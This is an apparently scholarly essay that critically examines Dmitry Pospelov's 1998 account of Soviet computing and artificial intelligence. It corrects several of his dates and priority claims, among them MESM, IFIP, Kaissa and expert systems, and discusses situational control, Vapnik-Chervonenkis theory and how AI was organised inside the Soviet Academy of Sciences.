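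Tsetlin and Bongard died within a few years of each other, and their school stopped meeting. Pospelov's other cases fit his emphasis on leaders less well. Gavrilov's school outlived him. Lupanov and Yablonsky's school took over *Проблемы кибернетики* after Lyapunov's death and produced another school under Yuri Zhuravlev. Gavrilov's school had a permanent base at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics, and Lupanov and Yablonsky's had one at Moscow State University. Tsetlin's seminar also had one, at the university's physics faculty, so a base alone cannot explain why some schools lasted. Successors may have mattered more, since several of Gavrilov's colleagues later led their own schools, whereas Pospelov names nobody who took over from Tsetlin and Bongard.

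Pospelov claims that nearly every school he describes was ahead of foreign work. He writes that Western science still could not match many of the results of Tsetlin and Bongard's school, but he names no Western work for comparison. He also writes that Glushkov's implementation of high-level languages in hardware was many years ahead of similar solutions abroad. However, the American company Burroughs had designed its B5000 computer around the programming language ALGOL in the early 1960s, before Glushkov's MIR machines appeared. The MIR went further in one respect, because the B5000 still had to compile programs before running them, but Glushkov's lead was smaller than Pospelov implies.

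### MESM and the founding of IFIP

Pospelov states that Lebedev's MESM, which started work in Kyiv in 1951, was the first computer in continental Europe. But mathematicians at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich were already using the Z4, built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, in 1950. The Z4 used electromechanical relays and read its programs from punched tape, whereas the MESM was electronic and stored its program in memory. The MESM can reasonably be called the first electronic stored-program computer in continental Europe, but Pospelov leaves out both qualifications, and without them his claim is false. Glushkov, who worked in the laboratory where Lebedev's team had built the MESM, was more careful in 1957 and called it the first electronic digital machine in the Soviet Union.

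Pospelov doesn't mention Zuse in the essay. He calls the machine that John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built in the United States the world's first computer and dates its start to May 1942, a year after Zuse had his Z3 running in Berlin. He also says the American ENIAC was the first to use the structure proposed by John von Neumann, in which the program sits in memory as data that the machine can alter. But von Neumann described that structure for a later computer, the EDVAC, and ENIAC's first programmers had to set up each problem with cables and switches.

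The other doubtful date is the founding of IFIP, the International Federation for Information Processing. Pospelov says that it arose in 1962 as the successor to an international federation of cybernetics. National computing societies founded IFIP in 1960, after UNESCO held a conference on information processing in Paris in 1959. The federation held its first congress under its own name in Munich in 1962, which may explain the mistake. The supposed descent matters more than the two-year error because it makes the world's main computing federation an offshoot of cybernetics. Pospelov sees Soviet informatics this way, but IFIP's history does not support extending the idea abroad.

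### Was there a lead to lose?

Pospelov dates the technical lag to the 1960s. He judges that the best Soviet transistor computers, such as the BESM-6 and the MIR-2, equalled leading foreign machines in architecture and in some ways surpassed them. But their components were already out of date, because Western manufacturers were replacing individual transistors with integrated circuits. Citing the American specialists Seymour Goodman and Wade Holland, he writes that the gap in computer technology had reached six or seven years by the end of the decade. He adds that the gap did not at first hold back theoretical research.

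A fellow participant, the computer engineer Boris Malinovsky, wrote the first full-length Russian history of Soviet computing, and Pospelov used it for his account of the early machines. In the introduction to the English version, *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010), the editor writes that the Soviet computer industry "always lagged behind those of the United States and Europe". The editor's reasons include the country's weak industrial base in 1917 and the lack of a large punched-card industry. The editor also insists that the early designs were original. When engineers could not obtain advanced components, they made their own or compensated with unusual architecture and better algorithms.

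This account agrees with Pospelov that Soviet designs were clever and components poor, but it dates the weakness in manufacturing much earlier. The USSR had led in some kinds of theory and in the design of individual machines, but never in manufacturing. Integrated circuits made that weakness much more damaging, since clever architecture could no longer make up for it.

Pospelov also attributes the lost lead to the way the work was organised. He says that when work on the third generation of computers began, the idea of software compatibility had not emerged in the USSR. Talented teams worked separately, without a state programme or common standards, so a program for one machine was generally useless on another. Yet he notes, without criticism, that in the early 1950s the state deliberately gave important work to several organisations at once, and he gives this as the reason several computers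 appeared so soon after the MESM.

In a 1957 article, Glushkov wrote that designers should already be thinking about standard instruction sets, so that people could write programs regardless of the type of machine. He also warned against treating speed as almost the only measure of a computer. Pospelov summarises the article as proof that leading specialists understood where computing was going, but leaves out the advice about standards. The idea of compatibility had appeared in the USSR seven years before IBM announced its compatible System/360 family in 1964, but no Soviet authority could make rival design teams and ministries adopt it.

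### Copying IBM

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government and its Eastern European allies decided to base a common family of computers, the Unified System (ES), on IBM's System/360. Pospelov calls this copying "fatal" for Soviet informatics. He writes that Soviet achievements in programming, operating systems and languages practically came to nothing afterwards.

There was a serious case for the decision. IBM had solved the problem Pospelov complains about, because a customer could move programs from a small System/360 to a larger one. A compatible machine could also run a huge stock of existing software, which Soviet programmers would have needed years to write. And a common standard let several countries divide the production of processors, disk drives and printers. Some leading Soviet designers preferred a partnership with the British company ICL, which could have supplied documentation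 and technical help. But ICL's System 4 followed an American design that was largely compatible with IBM's, so this route would not have preserved an independent Soviet architecture either.

Copying also had drawbacks. Engineers who reproduce a finished product start years behind it, and IBM announced the System/360's successor in 1970, before the first ES machines were in production. Copying took people and money away from Soviet designs and gave programmers less reason to write their own operating systems. But it did not cause the original lag, because in Pospelov's account the loss of pace came first, and the decision to copy was partly a response to it.

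His claim that achievement then almost ceased is also too strong. Lebedev's institute later developed the Elbrus computers, which did not follow IBM's architecture. Pospelov himself says that Soviet machine translation stayed at world level after other areas fell behind. The damage was probably greatest in general-purpose computers and their system software, where the ES series replaced domestic work most directly.

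### REFAL and ANALITIK

Pospelov cites two programming languages as examples of Soviet inventions that went to waste. One of them, REFAL, was created by Valentin Turchin in the 1960s. It grew out of Markov's "normal algorithms", a mathematical model that computes by replacing one string of symbols with another according to fixed rules, which made it well suited to rearranging algebraic formulas and processing text. Pospelov says that foreigners failed to recognise REFAL for reasons "far from science", and that it lost ground in the USSR after Turchin was forced to emigrate.

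The second half of this claim is plausible, since Turchin was a dissident who left for the United States in 1977 and Soviet institutions had little reason to promote his work. The first half needs evidence that Pospelov does not give. Turchin kept developing REFAL in New York and published on it in English, so Western researchers could read about it. They already had established languages for symbolic work, above all LISP, which may be enough to explain their lack of interest.

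The ANALITIK languages came from Glushkov's institute and let engineers work with formulas as well as numbers. They ran on the MIR computers, which Pospelov calls essentially the first personal computers, although they were too big for a desk. If size does not matter, the American LINC, a single-user laboratory computer from 1962, has an earlier claim. ANALITIK was closely tied to the MIR family, so programmers with other computers could not easily adopt it, however good it was. This incompatibility explains its limited adoption more than foreign neglect does.

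### Nationwide management systems

Pospelov's last example of failure is the effort to run the economy by computer. From the second half of the 1960s the government spent heavily on automated management systems for factories, branches of industry, regions and the whole state, and planned a nationwide data network. Officials tied these programmes to the promise of building communism. Pospelov calls the plans "Napoleonic" and says they were doomed because the necessary technical base did not exist.

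Poor equipment was certainly an obstacle to the network projects, but so were the institutions that would have had to share their information. Benjamin Peters, who later wrote a history of the projects, *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts much of the blame on competition between ministries and officials protecting their own interests. Better components would not have ended this rivalry, which had also helped to produce incompatible computers.

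Pospelov credits the programmes with some unintended benefits. They created dozens of institutes and many computing centres in enterprises, all of which needed trained staff. Universities and technical colleges began to train specialists in management systems, which he thinks later helped make informatics a mass profession.

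## Artificial intelligence in Pospelov's history

Pospelov covers artificial intelligence in a short chapter near the end of the opening essay. He traces the field's origins to the 1960s, when the public argued about whether machines could think and a few engineers and psychologists began to model how people solve problems.

### Objections to intelligent machines

By Pospelov's account, philosophers practically stopped attacking cybernetics after its official acceptance. He mentions one late exception, a pamphlet that S. G. Ivanov published in Leningrad in 1960, and calls it a faint echo of an old storm. Ivanov took from Lenin the principle that thought is a function of the brain, and concluded that only the human brain can think. He held that electronic machines could have no consciousness because they are built from inorganic matter. Pospelov does not refute the argument, which is weak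 because the fact that brains think does not show that nothing else can.

Pospelov then describes a joking letter that the cyberneticist Poletaev sent to the newspaper *Комсомольская правда*, in the voice of an engineer who wanted to replace the old culture with one based on computers. He writes that everyone who knew Poletaev recognised the prank, but that the letter set off a public quarrel between "physicists" and "lyricists", the champions of science and of the arts. In his account, a broad public now also objected to the idea of machines as intelligent as people.

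Pospelov dates the quarrel to the early 1960s and says Poletaev started it. But the writer Ilya Ehrenburg had started it in the same newspaper in September 1959, with an article about an engineer who had no time for art. Poletaev wrote to the paper that October to defend the engineer. Much of the argument was about whether people still needed poetry and music in a scientific age, and thinking machines played a smaller part than Pospelov suggests.

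Pospelov presents Kolmogorov's lecture "Автоматы и жизнь" ("Automata and Life") as part of the reply to this public unease. Kolmogorov gave it at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961 and began by saying that he meant it for mathematicians. That autumn the popular magazine *Техника – молодежи* ("Technology for the Young") printed a simplified version, which opened a long discussion with articles by Berg, Glushkov and Kolman. In 1962 the magazine also printed a talk by the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Pospelov quotes the accompanying note, which described Ashby's views as interesting but among the most extreme in the West, evidently because the editors still thought it wise to keep some distance from them.

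Поспелов и Фет reprint the lecture, and Pospelov praises its depth in the essay without summarising it. According to Kirtchik (2023), whose history *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* is based largely on the archives of the Academy of Sciences, Kolmogorov argued that scientists could in principle model the mind. He judged a system by what it does, whatever its material, and thought a very large number of elements, each doing only arithmetic, might together acquire qualitatively new properties. Kolman and Rosental had objected to a similar idea in 1955. Kolmogorov was much more sceptical about existing machines, and thought people who expected them to write poetry or music had an extremely simplified idea of creative work.

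Kirtchik also describes a serious philosophical critic whom Pospelov leaves out, the unorthodox Marxist Evald Ilyenkov. Ilyenkov challenged Kolmogorov and argued in 1966 that intelligence grows out of the shared activity of many generations. He therefore thought it was a mistake to pose the problem as a comparison between one brain and one machine. Pospelov is right that official philosophers no longer threatened the field as they had in 1953, but philosophical criticism continued, and Ilyenkov's was much better than Ivanov's. Pospelov also undermines his own account of a change of opponents by blaming "hard-headed philosophers" for blocking an institute of semiotics that the Academy's Presidium had approved by mid-1960.

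Pospelov mentions scientists' resistance to AI only in a parenthesis, in his account of the postponed cybernetics institute. He writes that some philosophers, and "unfortunately" some mathematicians and physicists, saw cybernetics as a refuge for weak specialists who built reputations on lightweight results. He adds that the same thing happened when work on AI began, but gives no names, dates or examples of such results, so readers cannot tell how far the critics were right.

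Germogen Pospelov made a similar complaint in an essay quoted by computer-museum.ru. He wrote that shallow or ill-informed scientists and administrators had treated AI as a harmless hobby, and that much of the research had become the "Cinderella of science" as a result. The essay is only partly independent support for Dmitry's account, because Dmitry co-edited the 1991 collection in which it appeared and the two men had worked together for years.

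### From psychonics to situational control

Pospelov came to AI through psychology. From 1964 to 1970 a seminar on psychonics met at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute, where engineers worked with psychologists including Bluma Zeigarnik, Vladimir Zinchenko and Veniamin Pushkin (1931–1979). The psychologists were to identify how people and higher animals pursue goals so that the engineers could imitate this in machines, and the engineers were to bring mathematical models into psychology. Kirtchik names Pospelov and Pushkin as the organisers, but Pospelov does not mention his own role in the opening essay.

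Many researchers at the time saw problem-solving as finding a way through a maze. At each fork the solver chooses among the available paths, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to avoid trying them all. The American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver on this idea. Pospelov accepts in the essay that it worked very well for games. But in their 1972 book *Мышление и автоматы* ("Thinking and Automata"), he and Pushkin objected that real problems seldom come with a ready-made set of choices. People first have to work out which facts matter and what they could do. They proposed a machine called a "gyromat", a word from a novel by Stanisław Lem, which would store a model of its surroundings and construct the maze itself.

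Pospelov writes that Pushkin's theory of thinking became the basis of situational control. Kirtchik adds that Pospelov relied heavily on Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers, and she names Tsetlin's work on automata as another source. Tsetlin and his colleagues believed that the parts of a large system reach a common goal more effectively by adjusting to one another locally than by following detailed central orders. Pospelov praises Tsetlin's school elsewhere in the essay but does not connect it with situational control. Kirtchik also stresses that the same idea, applied to management, ran against the official ideology of a centralised state, which Pospelov does not mention.

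Situational control was for systems such as seaports and cities. Each is unique, contains people who make their own choices, and has no single purpose that an engineer could express as a quantity to maximise. Yet experienced dispatchers manage to run ports. Pospelov wanted to record their knowledge in something close to their own language. In his 1986 book on the method, the basic rule has this form:

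*S*: *Q* –*U*→ *Q′*

Here *Q* is the current situation, *U* an action and *Q′* the situation the action should produce. *S* is the full situation, which also includes the state of the control system and the actions it currently allows.

In a hypothetical port, a ship carrying fruit is waiting offshore. A ship unloading steel occupies the only berth with a cold store and needs five more hours, while an ordinary berth nearby is empty. The program represents this as a set of objects and relations and first checks whether anyone needs to act. It then ignores details such as the ships' names and assigns the situation to a class, "urgent cargo blocked by cargo that can wait". Dispatchers have attached two decisions to this class: move the steel ship to the empty berth, or let it finish. The program compares the delays and likely loss of fruit that it projects for each decision, then recommends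 one. If a storm closes the empty berth, *S* changes and the program excludes the move.

The method saves work because a port can be in millions of situations but its dispatcher has far fewer possible decisions, so the designers need rules only for classes of situations. Pospelov also developed "pseudo-physical logics" to let a program reason with rough human judgements, such as "quite far" or "very close".

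### The claim about expert systems

Pospelov writes that situational control, which arose in the second half of the 1960s, largely anticipated the technology of expert systems, which AI researchers developed only in the mid-1970s. Expert systems are programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow field, such as diagnosing infections. The two approaches are similar in that designers write down what experts know as explicit rules and keep them separate from the general program that applies them, so they can add a rule without rewriting everything else.

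The dates support him less well. Researchers at Stanford began DENDRAL, usually considered the first expert system, in 1965, and by the end of the decade it was working out the structure of molecules from chemical data. Pospelov was working on related ideas at the same time, and published a paper in 1965 on building a model of a computer's environment in its memory and another in 1966 on dispatching. But he cites neither in the essay. For the origin of the method he cites his own 1986 book, and the earliest book on situational control in his list is by a collaborator, Yu. I. Klykov, from 1974. The evidence supports the more modest claim that Soviet researchers reached a similar idea independently at about the same time as the Americans.

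Situational control was in one respect more ambitious than the early expert systems. They mostly gave advice on one case at a time, while it was meant for places such as ports and power stations, which need decisions continuously. Evidence that it worked in practice is therefore especially important, but Pospelov says only that the method solved a number of practical problems and was still in use. Kirtchik is more cautious, and writes of "some applications, or at least real-world experiments" for this approach to AI. She judges the Academy's whole AI programme far more speculative than its American counterpart.

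Pospelov also credits the method with training people. Between 1967 and 1977 its supporters held about twenty conferences and schools, attended by several hundred specialists, who he says were ready to switch to AI immediately. Kirtchik reports that the USSR had only thirty to thirty-five specialists capable of leading an AI project in 1975, and that Germogen Pospelov estimated in 1986 that 250 people worked in the field. These figures do not contradict Dmitry Pospelov's, since attending a summer school is very different from leading a project, but they suggest that the switch was slower than he remembered.

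### Pattern recognition and chess

In his account of pattern recognition, Pospelov gives most credit to Bongard and Zhuravlev. To sort pictures, a program needs features to look for, such as corners, and a procedure for classifying pictures by those features. Pospelov says earlier researchers assumed that somebody had already chosen good features, while Bongard's group wrote programs that discovered them from examples. He says that similar results appeared abroad only six or seven years after Bongard's 1967 book. But in 1961 the Americans Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler had already described a program that generated and adjusted its own features. Pospelov may have been thinking of the more abstract features that Bongard's programs looked for, but he does not say so.

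Pospelov gives Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis much less attention than situational control, which has a paragraph of well over a hundred words. He covers their approach in three words, "метод статистических оценок" ("the method of statistical estimates"), in a list of three approaches from the Institute of Control Problems, and names them only in the reference list.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had asked when a rule that sorts its training examples correctly will also work on new ones. Their answer depends on the flexibility of the family of rules from which the program chooses. They measured this by *h*, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat surface can divide three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways. So for straight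 lines *h* = 3. With *n* training examples, the gap between a rule's error on those examples and its true error is very unlikely to be much larger than

√(*h* ln(*n*/*h*) / *n*),

leaving aside constants. A more flexible family of rules therefore needs more examples. The result holds whatever process generates the examples, as long as it generates them independently and does not change.

By 1998 the importance of the theory was easy to see. Vapnik was working in the United States, where he and his colleagues had developed support vector machines, one of the leading machine-learning methods of the decade. Pospelov nevertheless credits Zhuravlev's school with the world's first exact statement of the recognition problem, citing a 1978 article. Zhuravlev's algebraic approach was exact, but Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already stated the problem exactly in terms of probability in their 1974 book,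 which appears two entries earlier in the same reference list.

Kirtchik's history suggests why Pospelov might have passed over them. Neither man belonged to the Academy's AI bodies or took part in the international AI congresses the USSR hosted in the 1970s. The people who ran those bodies wanted to separate AI from statistical learning, which the Academy classed under "adaptive systems" and "bionics". Pospelov was the intellectual leader of this community, and his essay's emphasis matches its priorities.

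Pospelov mistakenly writes that the Soviet program Kaissa won the second world championship for chess programs. Kaissa won the first, in Stockholm in 1974, winning all four of its games. The American program Chess 4.6 won the second, in Toronto in 1977, where Kaissa tied for second place.

Pospelov attributes Kaissa's success to heuristics borrowed from chess players and to efficient ways of reducing the search. He cites a 1963 article by Alexander Brudno that describes one such way, in which a program that has found a reply refuting a move drops that move without examining the other replies. Kirtchik writes that the Academy's AI specialists did not count Kaissa as AI, because it relied on searching combinations rather than imitating how a human player thinks. One of her examples is a report by Dmitry Pospelov himself, from the Academy's papers of 1987. Yet in the 1998 essay he discusses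 Kaissa together with the first successful "intellectual programs". He may have changed his mind, or he may have defined AI more broadly when listing Soviet achievements than when the Academy was deciding what an AI council should cover.

### AI inside the Academy of Sciences

In Pospelov's essay, resistance to thinking machines comes from outside cybernetics, but Kirtchik found that many cyberneticians shared it. Lyapunov denied in 1954 that machines could think, and similar denials continued long after the campaign against cybernetics ended. In 1961 the engineer and science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov published "Игра" ("The Game"), a story in which 1,400 young mathematicians gather in a stadium and pass one another zeros and ones according to fixed rules. They only later learn that they have translated a Portuguese phrase into Russian. Dneprov concluded that imitating thought is different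 from thinking. The American philosopher John Searle made a very similar argument in 1980 with his "Chinese room".

Pospelov was a sceptic too. In 1976 he told the newspaper *Литературная газета* that no existing program could imitate natural intelligence, and he did not think such intelligence could be reduced to logic or calculation. He does not mention this view in his account of the resistance.

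Some of these denials may have been prudent, since claims about thinking machines had caused trouble in the early 1950s. But Kirtchik argues that the view had deeper roots, and she finds it among semi-dissident thinkers as well as orthodox Marxists. Germogen Pospelov still told the Academy in 1986 that artificial intelligence in the literal sense did not exist and never would, even while asking for more support for the field. Her argument is convincing for the people who ran the AI programme, but less so for Kolmogorov, who thought that a machine might in principle have a mind. Her argument also helps explain why dispatchers were so important to Dmitry Pospelov's work, since researchers who doubted that a machine could think could still try to use one to help people control a complicated system.

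Pospelov writes that AI developed rapidly from the early 1970s, but he leaves out its organisations. The Academy first used the name "artificial intelligence" officially in 1973, for a council under its systems analysis committee. A section within the Cybernetics Council followed in 1974, and Germogen Pospelov headed both. In 1975 the main international AI conference met in Tbilisi, with 220 foreign participants. One Soviet participant reported that the American papers were narrow and lacked theoretical justification but were "effective".

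In the following decade the field still had no journals, research centres or university departments of its own. The section became a separate Academy council only in 1987, after Germogen had warned about the state of Soviet information technology, and was placed under the division responsible for informatics and computer engineering. The Soviet Association for AI followed in 1989. In the essay, AI begins as one new field and gradually draws in almost every other part of informatics. Inside the Academy, AI took well over a decade to separate from cybernetics.

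### AI in the 1980s and 1990s

In the opening essay, Pospelov writes that from the 1980s the use of stored knowledge about a subject, and about how to solve problems in it, became the main paradigm of informatics. His examples are logical methods for proving that programs are correct and software that lets professionals give instructions in their own working language. He does not describe a decline of AI. As signs of the new stage, he cites three reference works that he edited or co-wrote: a three-volume handbook of AI (1990), a dictionary of AI (1992) and an encyclopedic dictionary of informatics (1994).

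Pospelov's description fits the hopes of the mid-1980s better than the state of informatics when the essay appeared. The knowledge-based approach attracted great interest in the 1980s, and Japan organised its national "fifth generation" computer project around it. But the commercial market for expert systems shrank at the end of the decade, and by 1998 statistical methods were gaining ground in AI. Most work on databases, networks and operating systems had never depended on stored expert knowledge.

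His two 1994 articles probably don't fill the gap entirely. Judging by its title, his history of AI stops before the Soviet collapse. The other article's title sounds optimistic, but that isn't enough to establish what he thought of the state of Russian AI.

Later studies present Pospelov mainly as ahead of his time. Tarasov quotes his 1982 definition, which said that AI research should study and model the human psyche to solve practical problems usually considered intellectual. Tarasov sees this as an early version of artificial general intelligence, the project of building machines with broad, human-like abilities. Kobrinsky (2023), in *D.A. Pospelov and the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Soviet Union*, emphasises the breadth of his interests, from managing large systems to new kinds of computer architecture. The summaries of both studies describe his contributions and do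 not attribute any explanation of decline to him.

Pospelov's publications from the 1990s suggest that he still saw AI as a field with a future. In 1995 he spoke at a workshop in Monterey, California, about semiotic models, his later name for descriptions of situations in signs and meanings. In 1996 he published an article on ten "hot spots" in AI research, and in 1999 he and Gennady Osipov wrote about "applied semiotics", the broader programme he had developed from situational control.

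Kirtchik offers an explanation, absent from Pospelov's essay, of what happened to the Soviet version of AI. Its supporters had promised better ways to manage a planned economy, but reformers turned to the market instead in the late 1980s, just as the Academy recognised the field. AI specialists then began to present their work as a general information technology. This explains why situational control lost its original purpose, but it explains less about the fate of AI research as a whole, which also suffered when state funding for science collapsed in the 1990s.
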